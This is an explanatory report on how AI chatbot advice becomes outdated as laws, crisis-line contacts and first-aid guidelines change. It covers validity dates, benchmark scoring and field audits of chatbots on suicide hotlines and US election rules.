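# Evaluating AI advice that goes out of date when laws and contacts change

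## What does it mean for AI advice to expire?

People's safety, home or income can depend on the advice they get from AI chatbots, and much of that advice relies on facts that change. Crisis lines change their numbers, legislatures move deadlines and rewrite tenants' rights, and medical bodies revise first-aid recommendations. An answer can agree with everything in the chatbot's training data, or everything its testers knew when they wrote the test, and still be wrong when somebody acts on it.

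A small change in German tenancy law shows how AI advice can expire. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of how language models handle amended statutes, describes a tenant who receives notice of termination on 10 February 2025. The tenant cannot find another flat and on 20 February emails the landlord an objection on grounds of hardship. The landlord rejects the objection because it was not a hand-signed letter. The legal question is whether the emailed objection is formally valid.

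The tenant's emailed objection is valid because section 574b of the German Civil Code requires only "text form", meaning a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it. Until the end of 31 December 2024, the section required a signed, written objection, so the landlord would have been right to reject the same email if the tenant had sent it that day.

The formality matters because a successful objection can keep the tenant in the flat. According to Haufe, a German legal publisher, a tenant whose landlord has pointed out the right to object must do so at least two months before the notice period ends. If the objection comes later, the landlord may refuse to continue the tenancy for that reason alone. A tenant who hears in February 2025 that emails do not count may post a signed letter, which also satisfies the newer rule and costs only the postage, or may conclude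 that the objection has failed and move out.

### The dates that decide an answer

The **validity period** of a fact or rule is the time during which it holds, from its effective date to its end date. For the signed-letter rule, that period ended on 31 December 2024. The text-form rule's period began the next day and has no foreseeable end date. A government tenancy bill of July 2026, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rechts der Wohn- und Geschäftsraummiete* (2026), lists sixteen amendments to the Civil Code, none of them to section 574b.

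The **effective date** is the day a new rule or contact starts to apply, which may be well after its announcement. The amending act, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), is dated 23 October 2024. It appeared in the federal law gazette on 29 October, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2025. Tenants therefore could not rely on the new rule until nine weeks after it was published.

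The **governing date** is the date whose rules decide the question. Often that is today. In the tenant's case it is the day of the email, even if a court considers the dispute in 2027. Lawyers call this principle non-retroactivity. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the version of the law in force when the legally relevant events occurred generally applies, with exceptions such as when a newer provision fills a gap or better protects the parties' rights.

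Picking the relevant event can take some legal knowledge, because it can differ between changes in the same bill. Under the July 2026 bill, the new rules on furnished flats would depend on when the parties signed the lease, the simplified procedure for modernisation costs would depend on when the landlord announced the work, and the protection for tenants in arrears would depend on when the breach occurred.

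With these terms the condition for correctness is short. An answer is right only if the governing date falls inside the validity period of the fact it uses. If a rule takes effect on day *s* and applies for the last time on day *e*, and *g* is the governing date, then the answer needs

*s* ≤ *g* ≤ *e*.

For the tenant, *g* is 20 February 2025. The text-form rule passes because its *s* is 1 January 2025 and it has no *e* yet. The signed-letter rule fails because its *e* is 31 December 2024. The model's release date and the date someone last edited a web page do not affect the result. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a model can find the right version and then misread it.

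An answer can rely on information that is too old or too new for the governing date. A **stale answer** was correct during an earlier validity period but is wrong for the governing date, such as the answer that the tenant's February 2025 email is invalid. A **current-version error** applies today's rule to an event governed by an earlier one. In another example from Prior and colleagues, a police officer in March 2017 orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking a judge, although a judge is on duty. The order would be lawful under the current Code of Criminal Procedure. But the provision that allows it took effect on 24 August 2017, so the officer had no such power in March, and a model that always prefers the newest rule will get this wrong.

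An old rule remains correct for the period it governed, even after a new one replaces it. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) make this point about customs rules in Bangladesh, where one duty rate can have several versions, each correct for its own period. They call finding the version that governs a given date "version resolution".

A rule sometimes needs more than one pair of dates. The act that changed section 574b also relaxed the form required for long commercial leases, but leases that already existed on 1 January 2025 kept the stricter rule for another year unless the parties amended them sooner. In the summer of 2025, two shopkeepers in the same building could therefore have been under different rules on the same day. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) mentions a legal informatics standard that can handle this because it records in-force,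 efficacy and application times separately. The paper itself uses the simplest definition, under which a document is out of date if another replaced it on or before the date in question. That works for the tenant's email but would give the wrong result for the shopkeeper with the older lease, so a validity period has to belong to a rule for a class of cases, not just to a piece of statutory wording.

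### Wrong, but not stale

Many wrong answers have nothing to do with time, so it helps to ask whether there is any date and place for which the answer would have been right.

Suppose a chatbot sends the tenant to a federal online portal for objections and gives a web address, but no such portal has ever existed. The model invented this answer, which resembles text it has seen about government services but has no source.

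Suppose instead that it says the landlord's notice is void because the landlord did not use the official form. This would be a valid point in Switzerland, where Article 266l of droit-bilingue.ch's *The Code of Obligations* requires landlords to give notice on a form approved by the canton. The rule is real and current, but useless to a tenant in Germany. Such an answer is misplaced, and the mistake is easy to make because both countries publish their tenancy law in German.

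Or suppose the chatbot warns that an objection without reasons is invalid. Neither version of section 574b makes reasons a condition, though the tenant should supply them if the landlord asks and may have to bear legal costs for failing to do so. The chatbot's answer was therefore never right. An invented answer was never right either, but an always-wrong claim can come from a real page or a common belief, so a search for support may find some.

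Stale answers are harder to catch than answers that invent a statute, misquote one or cite the wrong country's law, because they pass the checks that people usually make. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026), which traced the citations in 78,361 published legal answers, includes an answer that quotes an article of Vietnam's 2014 social insurance law word for word. The answer was right when it was written, but a new law replaced the old one on 1 July 2025, and nothing in the answer's text shows this.

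An answer can be out of date even when it is new. In that collection, 28,540 answers (36%) cite at least one law that is no longer in force. Most of these, 23,803, cite a law that was in force when the answer was written but has since been replaced. But 8,116 cite a law that had already lapsed when the answer was published. Another 4,817 cite a law that had not yet taken effect, which is the same mistake as telling a German tenant in December 2024 that an email will do. The groups overlap because one answer can cite several laws. These citations are not necessarily errors, since a repealed law may have been the right one to cite if the reader had asked about an event from years before.

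### Where a chatbot gets its facts

A chatbot can draw on its training, pages it looks up, and material from the company that runs it. Each can go out of date in a different way.

Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers so that it better predicts a huge body of text. The trained model holds a blend of what that text contained rather than separate, dated documents. The **knowledge cutoff** is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. A model that answers from training alone, without documents or search, is working **closed-book**. For their questions on recent amendments, Prior and colleagues drew the line at 1 November 2024, three days after the gazette printed the new section 574b. Training data up to that date might have included the amendment, but it would have included the signed-letter rule far more often, and always as the law in force.

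**Retrieval** means fetching documents or web pages and giving them to the model before it answers. This can give the model information from after its cutoff, but as Sobhani and colleagues point out, a search matches the meaning of a question and not its date. For example, the German Tenants' Association website has a lecture by a regional court judge, Siegmund (2024), titled *Widerspruch gegen die Kündigung und Fortsetzung des Mietverhältnisses (§§ 574ff. BGB)*. It gives the signed-letter rule as current law and adds that a version the Bundestag passed on 26 September 2024 will allow email. That was correct in September 2024, but a tenant who found the lecture the following February would learn that a change was coming, not that it had taken effect. The same site also has a later lecture, Weidt (2025), which gives the text-form rule and its effective date, but both lectures are by experts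 and match the tenant's question.

Official pages can also be out of date. In May 2024, the English translation of the Civil Code on Gesetze im Internet, the German government's statute site, included amendments only up to August 2021, with a notice that translations may be behind the German text. A **versioned source** addresses this by keeping every version of a text with the dates when it was valid, so a search can pick the version for the governing date.

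The last route is through the operator, the company or organisation that deploys the chatbot. Operators usually place instructions before the user's question, and these can include today's date or a list of emergency contacts. A model has no clock, so without a date it may reason as though the present fell within the period its training data covers. If the contact list comes from a **maintained directory**, a list that a named organisation keeps checking and correcting, then changes can reach the user. If an engineer pasted the list in once and never updated it, it goes out of date as contacts change. The operator may also have the chatbot add a **recency warning**, a statement that its information may be out of date, which alerts the user but doesn't correct the information.

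### How a test scores an answer

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method, so that different models are tested the same way. Its **answer key** is the stored set of correct answers. A program can score short answers. *LexKairos* (2026), a benchmark on time in law, includes questions on when a law takes effect, answered in year-month-day format, and whether a law was in force on a given day, answered yes or no.

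Advice is rarely just a date or a yes, so for longer answers testers write a **rubric**, a list of criteria that are each worth points. Prior and colleagues, whose benchmark has 312 questions, use four criteria: whether the conclusion is correct, whether the reasoning is correct, whether the answer identifies the right provisions, and whether it applies the right version of them. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so an **AI grader** usually does the scoring. This second language model receives the question, the tested model's answer and the key or rubric, and returns the marks.

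A stale answer to the tenant's question would say that the email is invalid because section 574b requires a signed letter. That conclusion is wrong because it relies on an outdated version of the section, but the answer could still earn full marks for identifying the right provision. A rubric with no criterion for the version would have no separate place to record that the answer used outdated law.

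The answer key needs a date too. The tenant's question states when the email was sent, so "valid" will always be the correct answer. If the question gave no dates and asked only whether a tenant may object by email, the correct answer would change on 1 January 2025. A grader using a 2024 key after that date would mark the outdated answer right and the current one wrong.

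## Which facts in safety advice change, how fast, and with what harm?

The German rule on tenants' objections changed once, on a date published in the law gazette nine weeks earlier. Many other facts that people's safety depends on change less neatly. When a phone number is replaced, the old one may keep working, stop working or pass to a new owner. A court may also suspend a rule without changing its text.

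### Crisis lines

In July 2022, the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, at 1-800-273-8255, became the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, with a number that is easier to remember. According to *988 Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency that oversees the line, the ten-digit number "remains functional" and connects callers to 988. It has no end date yet. Some chatbots still give the old number, which makes callers dial more digits to reach the same service.

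The 988 phone menu has been less stable. Callers could once press 3 to reach counsellors trained to support LGBTQ young people. SAMHSA (2025) announced in June that this option would end on 17 July. Monthly contacts had grown from about 2,000 in September 2022 to nearly 70,000, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025). Congress later ordered the service restored, and a June 2026 letter from HHS, SAMHSA's parent department, cites $33.1 million for the purpose. Lines for Life (2026), which runs crisis lines in Oregon, gives 30 September 2026 as the date of the option's return.

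The right answer to whether 988 has an option for LGBTQ youth therefore went from yes to no and back to yes in under fifteen months. The headline of Rummler's 20 July 2026 article, *One year later, 988 still doesn't have a hotline for LGBTQ+ youth*, stayed true for ten weeks. Before the option returned, SAMHSA's FAQ listed menu choices only for veterans and service members and for Spanish speakers. A model whose training data ended in early 2025 could now give the right answer by luck, while one with another year of data would probably have learned that the option no longer exists.

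Even the start of the first period is unclear. SAMHSA describes a pilot in the 2022 fiscal year, while *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line Under Pressure* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, dates it from March 2023. Anyone writing a test question about what the menu offered in January 2023 would have to choose between these dates.

A helpline can also close. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, ran one for more than twenty years, most recently with six paid staff and about 200 volunteers. On 31 March 2023 it told the staff that they would lose their jobs in June, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. When Gizmodo covered the closure that May, callers to (800) 931-2237 heard a recording that the helpline no longer took calls.

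The National Alliance for Eating Disorders acquired NEDA's former helpline number and redirected it to its own helpline, where licensed therapists answer on weekdays, according to its *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (2023). After that, an answer that gave the number as NEDA's would have named the wrong organization but still connected the caller to a therapist. The University of North Carolina avoids this confusion in its directory of support services, where the *National Eating Disorder Association (NEDA)* entry notes that the helpline has ended and refers readers to the Alliance.

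Callers were lucky with who took over the number. Phone companies routinely reassign disconnected numbers, so a former helpline number could go to a shop or a private person, and callers would end up describing a crisis to a stranger. Checking that a listed number still rings would not catch this, so whoever tests a contact list has to find out who answers.

### Medical instructions

The American Heart Association (AHA) changed its advice on choking in guidelines published on 22 October 2025. In 2020, it advised giving a choking adult or child abdominal thrusts (the Heimlich manoeuvre) until the object came out or the person became unresponsive. The new guidelines advise alternating five back blows with five abdominal thrusts, starting with the back blows. They also advise calling the emergency services. The AHA's *2025 BLS Science Summary Table* (2025) prints the old and new advice side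 by side.

The evidence for the change is modest. The American Heart Association's *Part 7*, its guideline on basic life support for adults, cites a cohort study of 709 people in which back blows cleared the airway more often than abdominal thrusts and were associated with fewer injuries. It also cites case reports of fatal injuries from abdominal thrusts. There are no randomised trials, and the AHA chose to alternate five back blows with five abdominal thrusts for consistency with its existing guidance for infants and children.

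Advice to treat choking with abdominal thrusts alone is out of date, because the American Heart Association (AHA) guidelines now recommend starting with back blows, which seem to work better and injure fewer people. The old advice is still more useful than the number of a closed helpline, since thrusts remain half of the sequence and a rescuer who gives only thrusts may well save somebody. A clearer case is the two-finger technique for infant chest compressions. The same guidelines eliminate it, according to the AHA's *Top Things to Know* (2025), so an answer that teaches it as the AHA's current method is out of date.

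### Rules

An amendment can leave two rules in force at once. Stevens & Bolton's *Employment tribunal time limits to double from October 2026* (2026), a law firm's note to employers, explains that the time limit for taking an employer to a tribunal in Britain goes from three months to six. The longer limit applies only if the act in dispute, or the last in a series of acts, happened on or after 1 October 2026. Someone dismissed on 28 September therefore has until late December to claim, while a colleague dismissed four days later has until the start of April. Going through conciliation first may extend either deadline. If both employees ask a chatbot the same question in early December, they need different answers.

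The longer time limit applies to contract claims if the job ended on or after 1 October in England and Wales, or on or after 9 November in Scotland, according to *Employment Tribunal Time Limits to Increase* by Thompsons, a firm that acts for trade unions.

Courts can suspend a rule without amending it. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dropped its requirement that patients collect mifepristone, an abortion drug, in person, which allowed telehealth prescriptions and delivery by post. On 1 May 2026 a federal appeals court temporarily reinstated the requirement nationwide (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026). Justice Alito of the Supreme Court then briefly put that order on hold. On 14 May, about half an hour after the hold expired, the Supreme Court suspended the order until the appeal is over, according to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court reinstates availability of mifepristone without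 in person appointment* (2026).

The wording of the FDA's 2023 rule was the same on 30 April, 2 May and 15 May, so comparing versions of the text would have shown no change. The Supreme Court's suspension has no fixed end date to enter in a database, because it lasts as long as the litigation. Some doctors and clinics also paused prescriptions until the legal position was clear, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court lifts block on mail-order abortion pills*. A patient with correct legal information could therefore still have gone to a clinic that would not prescribe.

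Other rules are already scheduled to change. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *ERA 2025 key dates crib sheet* (2026), a law firm's timetable for the British reforms, says the qualifying period for unfair dismissal falls to six months on 1 January 2027. In early December 2026 the period is still two years. An employee with one year's service who asks then whether they have this protection needs to know that they don't yet have it and when the rule will change.

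### How often facts change

Few people have measured how fast such facts change. The best-known figures for medicine come from *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007). Shojania and colleagues followed 100 systematic reviews, looking for new evidence that would alter a review's conclusions or greatly change the size of an effect. Such evidence appeared within 5.5 years for half of the reviews, within two years for 23% and within one year for 15%. For 7% it already existed on the day of publication. A review can need updating without making any instruction to a patient wrong, so these figures probably overstate how fast first-aid advice expires.

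Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, 2026) collected 21,040 versions of the 3,696 articles in France's general tax code, an average of 5.69 per article, for a benchmark on tax questions. Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has had 94 versions.

This is a count, not a yearly rate, which would require the age of each article. A new version may change only a cross-reference and not the substance. The average also hides an uneven pace. France's standard rate of corporate income tax was 33⅓% in 2018 and fell in each of the next four years, to 25% in 2022, where it has stayed. An estimate based on those four years would have predicted several more changes by now, while one based only on the years since would predict none.

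### A simple model of expiry

Even a rough rate is enough to estimate how much of a contact list is out of date. Assume that each entry changes at a constant rate of λ changes per year. Divide a period of *t* years into *n* short steps. In each step the entry has a chance of about λ*t*/*n* of changing, so its chance of getting through all of them unchanged is (1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ*t*) as the steps get shorter. The chance that the entry is stale after *t* years is therefore

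1 − e^(−λ*t*).

Now suppose that somebody checks the whole list every *T* years and corrects every error. Just after a check nothing is stale, and the stale share then grows until the next one. Its average over the interval is

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) d*t* = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*).

When λ*T* is small, this is close to λ*T*/2, so checking twice as often roughly halves the stale share.

Each contact in an imaginary list of 200 has a 10% chance of changing within a year, which corresponds to λ = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The results below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the true rate for crisis lines.

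| Full check | Stale just before a check | Stale on average | Average number of stale contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five years | 41% | 22% | 45 |
| Every year | 10% | 5.1% | 10 |
| Every three months | 2.6% | 1.3% | 3 |

Moving from yearly to quarterly checks cuts the average from ten stale contacts to three, and costs 600 more checks a year.

We can test the constant-rate assumption against the data on systematic reviews. A median of 5.5 years implies a λ of about 0.126 per year, which predicts that 12% of reviews will need updating within one year and 22% within two. Shojania and colleagues found 15% and 23%, which is fairly close. The model's largest error is on the day of publication, when it predicts that no reviews are out of date, but 7% already were. Similarly, a contact list compiled by copying older lists could contain wrong entries from the start.

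### Why the calendar is a poor guide

The model treats changes as independent events that can come on any day, but laws tend to change in batches. French finance laws amend the tax code every year. In Britain, Penningtons Manches Cooper's timetable for October 2026 includes changes to the tribunal time limit, new trade union rights, stronger duties to prevent sexual harassment and tighter rules on tips.

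Suppose an advice service keeps a list of 40 employment rules and checks it every quarter, including on 15 September and 15 December. If ten of the rules change on 1 October, the September check finds nothing wrong, and a quarter of the list is then out of date for almost eleven weeks. Checking on 1 October instead would have taken the same effort and left no gap. When rules change in batches, errors also appear together, so a worker with several related questions may get several wrong answers in one conversation. An average stale share of one or two per cent would not show this clustering.

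The service could have known about 1 October well in advance. Wrigleys, another law firm, listed the date among upcoming changes, alongside a new rule on union ballots due on 25 August. SAMHSA's FAQ gives deadlines for phone companies to route 988 calls and texts by the user's approximate location instead of their area code, which affects which local centre they reach. Smaller wireless companies must do this for calls by 14 December 2026 and for texts by 16 October 2028. The French tax collection already holds versions with start dates as late as 2031. With notice like this, a maintainer can store the new entry beside the old one and have the system switch to it on the effective date.

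Advance notice can be wrong, though. An earlier article by Thompsons said that contract claims would keep the three-month limit, but the firm's later page includes them in the extension. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* says the change will come on 1 October 2026 but, a paragraph later, says that all employees "now have six months". Someone who read only the second statement in September would have got the rule wrong. A scheduled change therefore needs to be checked again on the day it is due.

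Some changes come with little or no public notice, as the appeals court's order on mifepristone did. The order was suspended after only two weeks, so a quarterly review could have missed the episode. Reviewers can catch such changes by following the court case or calling the helpline. Checks triggered by events still work better than scheduled checks when there is an event to watch for, but a periodic check of the whole list is worth keeping for entries that change unnoticed.

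### Harm does not follow the error rate

The expected harm from a stale fact is the product of how often the chatbot gives it, how likely it is to make the user's plan fail before they can correct it, and how much they then lose. A very common mistake can do little harm if either of the other two factors is close to zero, so the number of stale answers is a poor measure of the damage they do.

The number of outdated answers a chatbot gives can be a poor measure of harm, because some old phone numbers still work. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people ask each of two chatbots for a crisis line. The first gives half of them the old ten-digit suicide line number, which still connects. The second gives 1% of them a helpline number that has gone dead. A test that counted outdated answers would find 5,000 from the first chatbot and 100 from the second, and so rank the first as fifty times worse,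 even though all of its users can get through and 100 of the second's cannot.

A disconnected helpline number is the most harmful kind of outdated advice. Many of the people who contacted NEDA's helpline were suicidal, dealing with abuse or in a medical emergency, according to WHYY. Someone in that state discovers that the number is wrong just when they need help, and may not try another. A number that now belongs to a stranger is about as harmful, and worse if the caller reveals something private before realising. Small error rates also matter more when many people need the service. GAO, the US government's audit office, counted about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats to 988 from July 2022 to September 2025, or roughly 490,000 a month. If people had tried a dead number first in one of every thousand cases, about 490 attempts would have failed each month.

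A missed legal deadline is the next most serious harm. The loss can be permanent, but it is usually money or a job rather than a life, and the user often has weeks to find the mistake. The harm depends heavily on whether the chatbot overstates or understates the limit, and on when the user asks. If it tells the worker dismissed on 28 September that the limit is six months, a current-version error, that worker may wait until February and lose the claim. If it tells the colleague dismissed on 2 October that the limit is three months, the colleague merely hurries. But in mid-January the same stale answer implies that the deadline has passed, and the colleague may give up a claim that is still open for another two and a half months.

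Outdated choking advice is harder to rank. Someone could die, and a rescuer has no time to look anything up. But the old instruction still works for some people, and without randomised trials nobody can say how many more would survive if rescuers gave back blows first. For an individual user, it probably ranks above the missed deadline because death is so much worse than a lost claim, but it is much less certain how often the difference matters.

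Advice that misses the return of 988's LGBTQ option does less harm, because a caller who makes no selection still reaches a crisis counsellor, though perhaps not one with the specialist training. Giving the old suicide line number does the least harm, but only because it still forwards calls. If the operators ever disconnect it, any chatbot still giving it will send people in crisis to a dead line.

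## How often do deployed chatbots give stale advice?

ChatGPT was still giving out the old suicide-line number more than two years after 988 replaced it, but nobody seems to have published how often this happened. Most field audits, in which testers put ordinary users' questions to chatbots and check the answers, give a single rate for all wrong answers, so readers cannot tell how many of those answers were once right. But a June 2026 audit of voting advice counted outdated answers separately and found that they made up 6% of the English answers.

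### Crisis lines

In 2023, about a year after the 988 crisis line opened, CNN asked ChatGPT about suicide. ChatGPT named no service at first and gave the lifeline's older ten-digit number only after more questions, according to *ChatGPT's Responses to Suicide, Addiction, Sexual Assault Crises Raise Questions* (2023), a note from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center. The note also describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT 23 questions about health, addiction and violence. They judged 91% of the answers accurate, but only 22%, or about five, referred the user to a service. Five referrals are too few to estimate how often ChatGPT gives stale contacts, even if the researchers had called every number.

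*An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* compared Bing Chat, ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard. All three gave a hotline number, but only Bing gave 988. The other two probably gave the lifeline's old number, though the paper reports only that they did not give 988. In a second phase of the study, the chatbots emphasized 988 more.

A much larger test followed in late 2024. Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide and put each one 100 times to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produced 9,000 answers. They mainly wanted to know whether the chatbots would answer risky questions directly, and 13 clinicians had rated the risk of each question beforehand. Where a chatbot deflected or refused, the researchers also noted whether it offered a hotline number. ChatGPT "consistently" sent users to the older one, according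 to Petrova (2025), in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. The version they tested was GPT-4o mini, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*

The repetition makes this stronger evidence than CNN's handful of questions, because one stray answer could not have produced a consistent pattern. But "consistently" could mean nearly every referral or just a clear majority, so it doesn't give a rate. It also leaves out the answers in which ChatGPT made no referral.

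*Beyond Simulations* later reused McBain's 30 questions on four models and collected 12,000 answers. These answers could have shown whether chatbots had switched to 988, but the AI grader scored whether each answer responded directly to the question, not whether the helpline numbers in it still worked.

Chatbots sometimes give contacts that are wrong for the user's location rather than out of date. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 2,046 messages suggesting a mental health crisis to five models three times. They ran the tests outside the United States and found that the models commonly gave generic or American contacts, though they give no rate. A US helpline is the wrong contact for a caller in Spain, whatever the date.

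The team also warns about helplines that have closed or never existed, but its scoring was poorly suited to finding them. The AI grader, which followed a protocol written by experts, could detect a phone number in an answer, but it probably had only its own training to judge whether the number reached a working helpline.

### An audit that counts outdated answers

Advice about voting rules is easier to audit because election offices publish the right answers and many of those answers change with every election. Fortune (2024) reported that election officials and AI researchers tested several chatbots before the 2024 presidential primaries and warned that the chatbots named polling places that did not exist and gave answers based on "rehashed, dated information".

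In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) separated ordinary voter questions from prompts that tested reactions to false claims about elections. They work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. In mid-June 2026 they questioned six companies' free default models about ten US states, with web search switched on. They asked 15 ordinary voter questions per state in both English and Spanish, which gave 900 answers in each language.

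Before scoring the chatbots' answers, the researchers wrote complete reference answers from official sources, including any changes due later. An AI model then flagged possible errors in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts coded those answers by hand. One code covered answers that presented "prior-cycle logistics or recently changed laws as current guidance", and another covered answers that were wrong for any other reason.

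In English, 6% of the answers were outdated and another 6% were otherwise wrong. A further 16% were mostly right but were unclear or left out something a voter might need. In Spanish, 18% of the answers were outdated or otherwise wrong, compared with 12% in English.

DeepSeek V4 Pro produced over half of the outdated English answers. It relied on past election cycles in 20% of its answers, or about 30 out of 150. Across all six models, 6% of the 900 English answers were outdated, or about 54, so the other five models produced about 24 between them, roughly 3% of their 750. A voter's risk of getting stale advice therefore depended heavily on which chatbot they used.

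How often the chatbots gave stale advice also depended on the question. If Arizona officials cannot verify the signature on a ballot, the voter has five calendar days after Election Day to fix it, under a temporary law for the 2024 to 2026 elections. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the earlier law's deadline of five business days. Election Day in 2026 was Tuesday 3 November, so the real deadline fell on Sunday 8 November and the outdated one on Tuesday 10 November. A voter who trusted the chatbot could have been two days late. Because the law is temporary, the stale answer may become right again at a later election.

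Meta's Muse Spark model gave 4 August as the date of Arizona's primary, although the state had moved it to 21 July a few months before the test. Anyone who relied on that date would have missed the primary by two weeks.

Other outdated answers were less harmful. In Minnesota, models said that the witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, but since 2024 any adult US citizen can do it. A voter who finds a registered voter still meets the newer rule, and is harmed only if they cannot find one and give up. In Pennsylvania, all six models said in at least one of the two languages that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope could get a mail ballot rejected, although a court had ruled in 2025 that it could not.

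De la Fuente and colleagues also compared the models' scores within each state. In Arizona no model got more than 70% of its answers fully right, and the best and worst were only 23 percentage points apart. The researchers suggest that up-to-date information was hard for any model to find, which is plausible for the signature deadline, where five of the six models repeated the same superseded rule. In Ohio the scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which points to differences between the models. But each model gave only 30 answers per state across both languages, so a single question could move its score by almost seven percentage points.

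The 6% probably overstates the national rate because ISD chose the ten states partly for their recent rule changes and pending lawsuits.

### No errors, but missing candidates

The States United Democracy Center, a US nonprofit, got much better results with simpler questions. In September and October 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI how to register to vote and when the primary and general elections were in six states. They checked 497 answers against official state websites and found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, they collected another 402 answers to a longer list of questions, mostly about three of the same states, and found no errors (States United, *AI and Elections*, 2026).

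The researchers used a single code for inaccurate answers, whether the claims were stale, invented or misplaced. They separately recorded whether an answer contained historical information, but such an answer isn't necessarily stale, because a chatbot can correctly mention an old deadline as history.

Some of the 402 answers could hardly have been wrong. In early February, Google began replacing its written summaries on election topics with a bare list of links, and at least 79 of the answers took that form. That leaves at most 323 with any prose to check. If each of those had the same chance *p* of containing an error, independently of the others, the chance of finding none would be

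(1 − *p*)³²³.

This drops below 5% only when *p* is above about 0.9%, so the result is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 1%. The real uncertainty is larger because repeated answers to the same few questions are not independent, but the error rate on these questions was clearly low.

In early 2026, around the time of this second round, Arizona also moved its primary from 4 August to 21 July. The same answer to "When is the primary election in Arizona?" could therefore have been right one week and wrong another.

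Some stale answers may also have been coded as incomplete rather than inaccurate. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers. States United coded these lists as incomplete because the people on them were running. But a list that was complete in December is stale if it lacks someone who entered the race in January. Other lists may have omitted minor candidates who had been running all along. Comparing each list with the field on earlier dates would show which lists were out of date. Arizona, where at least nine candidates had declared and filing was still open, accounted for most of the gaps.

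States United found no errors in its early 2026 audit, while ISD found 12% of answers wrong in June, though both audits covered Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. They tested different products, but the questions probably explain much of the gap. States United asked for basic facts such as election dates. ISD asked about those too, but over half of its questions concerned rules particular to one state or changes that were recent or upcoming.

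Chatbots can give different answers about the same fact depending on how a tester asks. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on their mail ballots, but in 2026 officials can still use the signature to verify a ballot that lacks the number. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the signature check. An audit that asked only direct questions would have missed most of this problem.

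### The dispute over the October test

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Innovating for the Public Good, another US nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test, using Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word as questions. It had collected 151,872 answers by late October, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The error rates come from an October sample, but the announcement does not give the sample's size or explain how the researchers checked it.

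In that sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were "outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact". The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

If each product contributed the same number of answers, these figures imply that the five products other than Claude and Copilot averaged about 8%. Because the rates differ between products, a typical voter's chance of getting a wrong answer depends on which chatbots people use, and ChatGPT is by far the most popular in the United States. The overall rate therefore doesn't measure that chance.

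Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active in the part of the work done through its API, the interface that developers use to connect their own software to a model. The nonprofit replied that it had separately tested Claude through the API and on the web and found the answers comparable. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of a story by the US broadcaster NPR, reports both statements.

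Anthropic is right that a tester who uses the API may not get the instructions that the company gives its own chatbot. De la Fuente and colleagues list the same problem among the limitations of their audit. An API test also misses anything that the website shows around the answer. States United notes, for example, that Claude's site shows a banner directing people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter service. Such a banner may keep a voter from relying on a wrong deadline in the chatbot's answer, but it doesn't correct the answer.

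The nonprofit's comparison would resolve the objection if it covered the same voting questions and scored them in the same way. The word "comparable" is too vague to show that it did. Anthropic's reply, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, also gives no error rate for the website.

ISD's June results fit the ranking of the two products. In English, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But ISD tested both models through their APIs, so its results don't show whether Anthropic is right about its website. Even if Anthropic is right, wrong answers through the API would matter because other companies build chatbots on it.

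### What a pooled error rate hides

The October test put outdated and inaccurate answers in one category, so its published rate doesn't show how many answers were outdated. For one Michigan congressional district, the 4th, Claude listed deadlines for registering to vote that fell after the real ones. It may have made them up, or it may have taken them from 2024. Election Day was 5 November that year, so any deadline counted back from it came two days later in the month than in 2026.

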